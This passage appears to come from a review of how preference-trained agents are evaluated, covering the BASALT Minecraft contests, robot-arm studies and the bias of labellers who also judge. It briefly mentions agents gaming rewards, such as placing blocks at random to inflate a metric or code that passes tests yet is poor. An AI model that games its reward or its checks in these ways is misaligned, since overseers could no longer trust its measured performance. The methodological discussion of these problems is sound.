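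The third team, NotYourRL, scored 0.55 and came closest to testing preference learning. It followed the method of Ibarz and colleagues, but had no time to collect human labels and used fixed rules instead:

- A clip of a human demonstration beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random play.
- A later clip beats an earlier one from the same episode.

The reward model predicted more than 80% of these labels correctly on every task, but training on it brought no visible improvement. The team instead submitted the agent that had only imitated the demonstrations. Under these rules, the labels depended on whether a clip looked human or came late in an episode, not on whether a waterfall was beautiful. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what human labels could have done.

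#### 2022: preferences against imitation

In 2022 the competitors started from VPT, a large model that could already move around in Minecraft, and two teams built systems around human preferences. The table shows their scores from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023). The last column rescales them so that the random agent scores 0 and the average of two human experts is 1, as in a normalised return.

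| Agent | Approach | Score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | – | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| GoUp (first) | Hand-written rules, image recognition and imitation | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copies actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| voggite (third) | Improved imitation | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.32 | 0.28 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and human preferences | −0.36 | 0.27 |
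| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward model based on preferences | −0.38 | 0.27 |
| Random agent | – | −1.35 | 0.00 |

Preference learning did not beat imitation. Both preference-based systems scored about the same as the baseline, and the three prize-winners relied on demonstrations, hand-written rules or both.

This is weak evidence against preferences in general. When the organisers retrained the leading agents, they allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days on one graphics processor for all four tasks together. KABasalt's main contribution was to make VPT work with existing software for preference learning. Neither competition included a direct test, which would run one team's system with and without its human labels.

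KAIROS's score fell from 0.67 to −0.36, but the team used a different method in the second year and faced different opponents, so the fall doesn't mean that the team got worse. A score based on contests only compares an agent with the others that took part.

#### What a contest costs

In the first contest, the judges called 80% of comparisons a draw. In the second, judges from an online crowdsourcing platform called between 28% and 44% a draw, depending on the task. Milani and colleagues note that the change of judges may explain part of the difference.

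Draws increase the number of comparisons needed to separate agents of similar quality. Suppose one agent wins 55% of the comparisons that aren't draws. Its lead reaches twice the standard error after about 400 such comparisons. Getting that many takes about 560 comparisons in total if 28% are draws, and 2,000 if 80% are. The 3,049 comparisons of 2022 took 273 hours, or 5.4 minutes each. At that rate, 560 comparisons would take about 50 hours of judging and 2,000 would take about 180. A teacher who compares clips of one or two seconds needs only a few seconds for each answer.

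Shah and colleagues think a second round of judging could well have changed the order of the top three in 2021. The public leaderboard used fewer comparisons, and its order was completely different from the final ranking, so competitors couldn't rely on it to tell whether a change had improved their agent.

A single verdict also doesn't show why a player lost, so the judges in 2022 answered several questions about each pair, such as which player chose the better location for its waterfall. Their answers show that GoUp created waterfalls almost as reliably as the human experts but was much worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture. Milani and colleagues suggest checking the judges by looking at their answers about the random agent, which should do badly on every question except the one about causing the least harm.

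### Robots trained on human preferences

Researchers usually evaluate physical robots by counting successful attempts. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to set a table, move toast to a plate, fold a pair of shorts and put a cube in a requested bowl. They suspected that "which is better overall?" is often a poor question to ask labellers. If one attempt moves the toast with the gripper and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, the labeller has to weigh hygiene against success.

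Their method asks for a separate preference on each criterion:

1. A labeller watches two complete attempts and compares them on several criteria, such as speed and hygiene. For the toast, labellers wrote their own criteria, and 295 pairs of videos produced more than 1,400 labels.
2. A reward model receives the video and the name of a criterion, and learns to give a score that fits the labels on that criterion.
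3. The policy learns to copy every recorded attempt, good or bad, with the attempt's scores written into its instructions. A slow, careful attempt teaches it what a low score for speed and a high one for care look like.
4. When the robot performs the task, the instructions ask for the scores that the user wants.

The table shows success rates from about 20 attempts per method and task:

| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
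|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation, with the robot's own successes added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall preference, several times as many pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Separate preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

Ordinary preference labels did no better than imitation on average, even with several times as many pairs. The cube task is part of the reason, because an overall preference doesn't show which of three bowls the user wants this time. But separate preferences were also well ahead without that task, averaging 73%, compared with 39% for the better of the two overall-preference methods and 40% for the better form of imitation.

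With 20 attempts, some of the individual differences could be due to chance. The robot folded the shorts 11 times with separate preferences and 6 times with the best alternative, which is not a clear difference. The result for toast, 14 successes against 6, is more convincing.

In simulation, overall preferences did much better. On a task where the robot had to put two objects into the correct boxes in the correct order, they led to success rates of 73% and 79%, compared with 4% and 9% for the two forms of imitation and 84% for separate preferences. Few of the recordings for this task were complete successes, so imitation had few good examples to copy. Whether preferences beat imitation therefore seems to depend heavily on the quality of the demonstrations and on how well one question can capture the task.

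*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained policies without any labels for the new task. The method uses labelled clips of related tasks to learn what distinguishes a better clip from a worse one, such as a more direct approach to an object. It then looks for pairs of clips from the new task that differ in a similar way and copies the labels to them. Using policies trained in simulation, a real robot arm stacked one cube on another in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. With PEARL, an earlier transfer method, it succeeded in 2 of 10 and 1 of 10. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but the combined difference of 13 successes to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

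Anyone can check whether one cube is on top of another, so these trials hardly need a judge, but peeling a vegetable does need one. *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026) fine-tunes a robot's base policy on human preferences. A peel counts as successful if a person gives it an overall score above 3 for thickness, length and continuity. This score covers qualities that are hard to put in a formula. The robot's own sensors also measure thickness, which can reveal that a peel is thicker than it looks.

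### Language models

Language models are the largest case of learning from human comparisons without a reward from the environment. Developers often evaluate the finished model with comparisons too, by showing a judge answers from two systems. Like a BASALT score, the resulting win rate depends on the opponent and on what the judge can notice. A judge who can't check the facts may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

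For some requests, a program can check the answer by comparing a mathematical solution with the known result, running tests on code or verifying a formal proof. Laboratories now use such checks as rewards wherever they can, and rely on preferences more for qualities such as clarity and tone. A checkable reward turns the problem back into ordinary reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. But the reward covers only what the program checks, so code that passes every test may still be unreadable or fail on untested inputs.

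### When the labeller is also the judge

In several of these studies, the people who labelled the clips also assessed the results. Christiano and colleagues did both for their three new behaviours. Three of the four researchers in the freeform preference study ran the robot experiments, including collecting the preferences.

This makes the evaluation partly circular. Suppose a labeller watches a walking robot from the side and can't see that it drifts towards the camera. The labels don't penalise the drift, so the robot may learn to walk that way. If the same person then judges the trained robot from the same angle, they will give it full marks. The labeller's mistake affects both training and testing, so the test can't reveal it. On a masked benchmark, a true reward computed from the robot's position could expose the problem.

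How much this matters depends on the goal. A backflip is easy to recognise, and a viewer who doubts the researchers' verdict can watch the video. Whether a movement is graceful is much more open to interpretation. If the robot is meant to suit one person's taste, that person is the right judge. They can still judge new attempts in shuffled order, without knowing which agent produced each one. In Cheng and colleagues' study, students labelled clips under similar conditions.

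For a goal that other people share, independent judges remove the bias of someone who hopes the agent will succeed. BASALT used judges who had no part in building the agents, and in 2022 it required them to explain their choices. The organisers discarded 417 low-quality answers after checking the explanations. But independent judges who watch from the same camera angle will also miss the drift, so detecting it requires a second camera or a physical measurement, such as the thickness of the peel.

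Held-out raters are people who receive the same instructions as the labellers but contribute no labels. If the original labeller prefers the trained robot to an imitation baseline in 90% of comparisons but held-out raters prefer it in 60%, much of the apparent improvement reflects that labeller's own taste. If both figures are close to 90%, the robot has probably learned something that people generally want, or the raters share the labeller's blind spots.

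Written criteria help most if researchers set them before training. A measure chosen afterwards may favour what the agent does well or omit something it does badly, as the pole-swinging measure omitted speed. Standards can also shift during training. When Torne and colleagues taught the robot to fold shorts, labelling focused first on whether each fold happened at all, and later on wrinkles and alignment. This is sensible for teaching, but it makes scores from different stages incomparable. A judge can avoid the problem by comparing early and late attempts side by side.

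Researchers can also make an agent look better than it is by publishing only its best attempts. BASALT fixed the starting worlds for its tests so that teams could not do this. Milani and colleagues suggest monitoring simple measures during training, such as how far an agent moves or how many blocks it places. An agent that never places a block, for example, cannot have built a house. They warn against training on these measures, because an agent could easily exploit them by placing blocks at random.

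None of these precautions produces a single correct score when careful raters disagree about what they want. If half prefer a fast robot and half prefer a cautious one, an average rating describes neither group. Researchers can instead report how many raters preferred each robot, and on which criteria.
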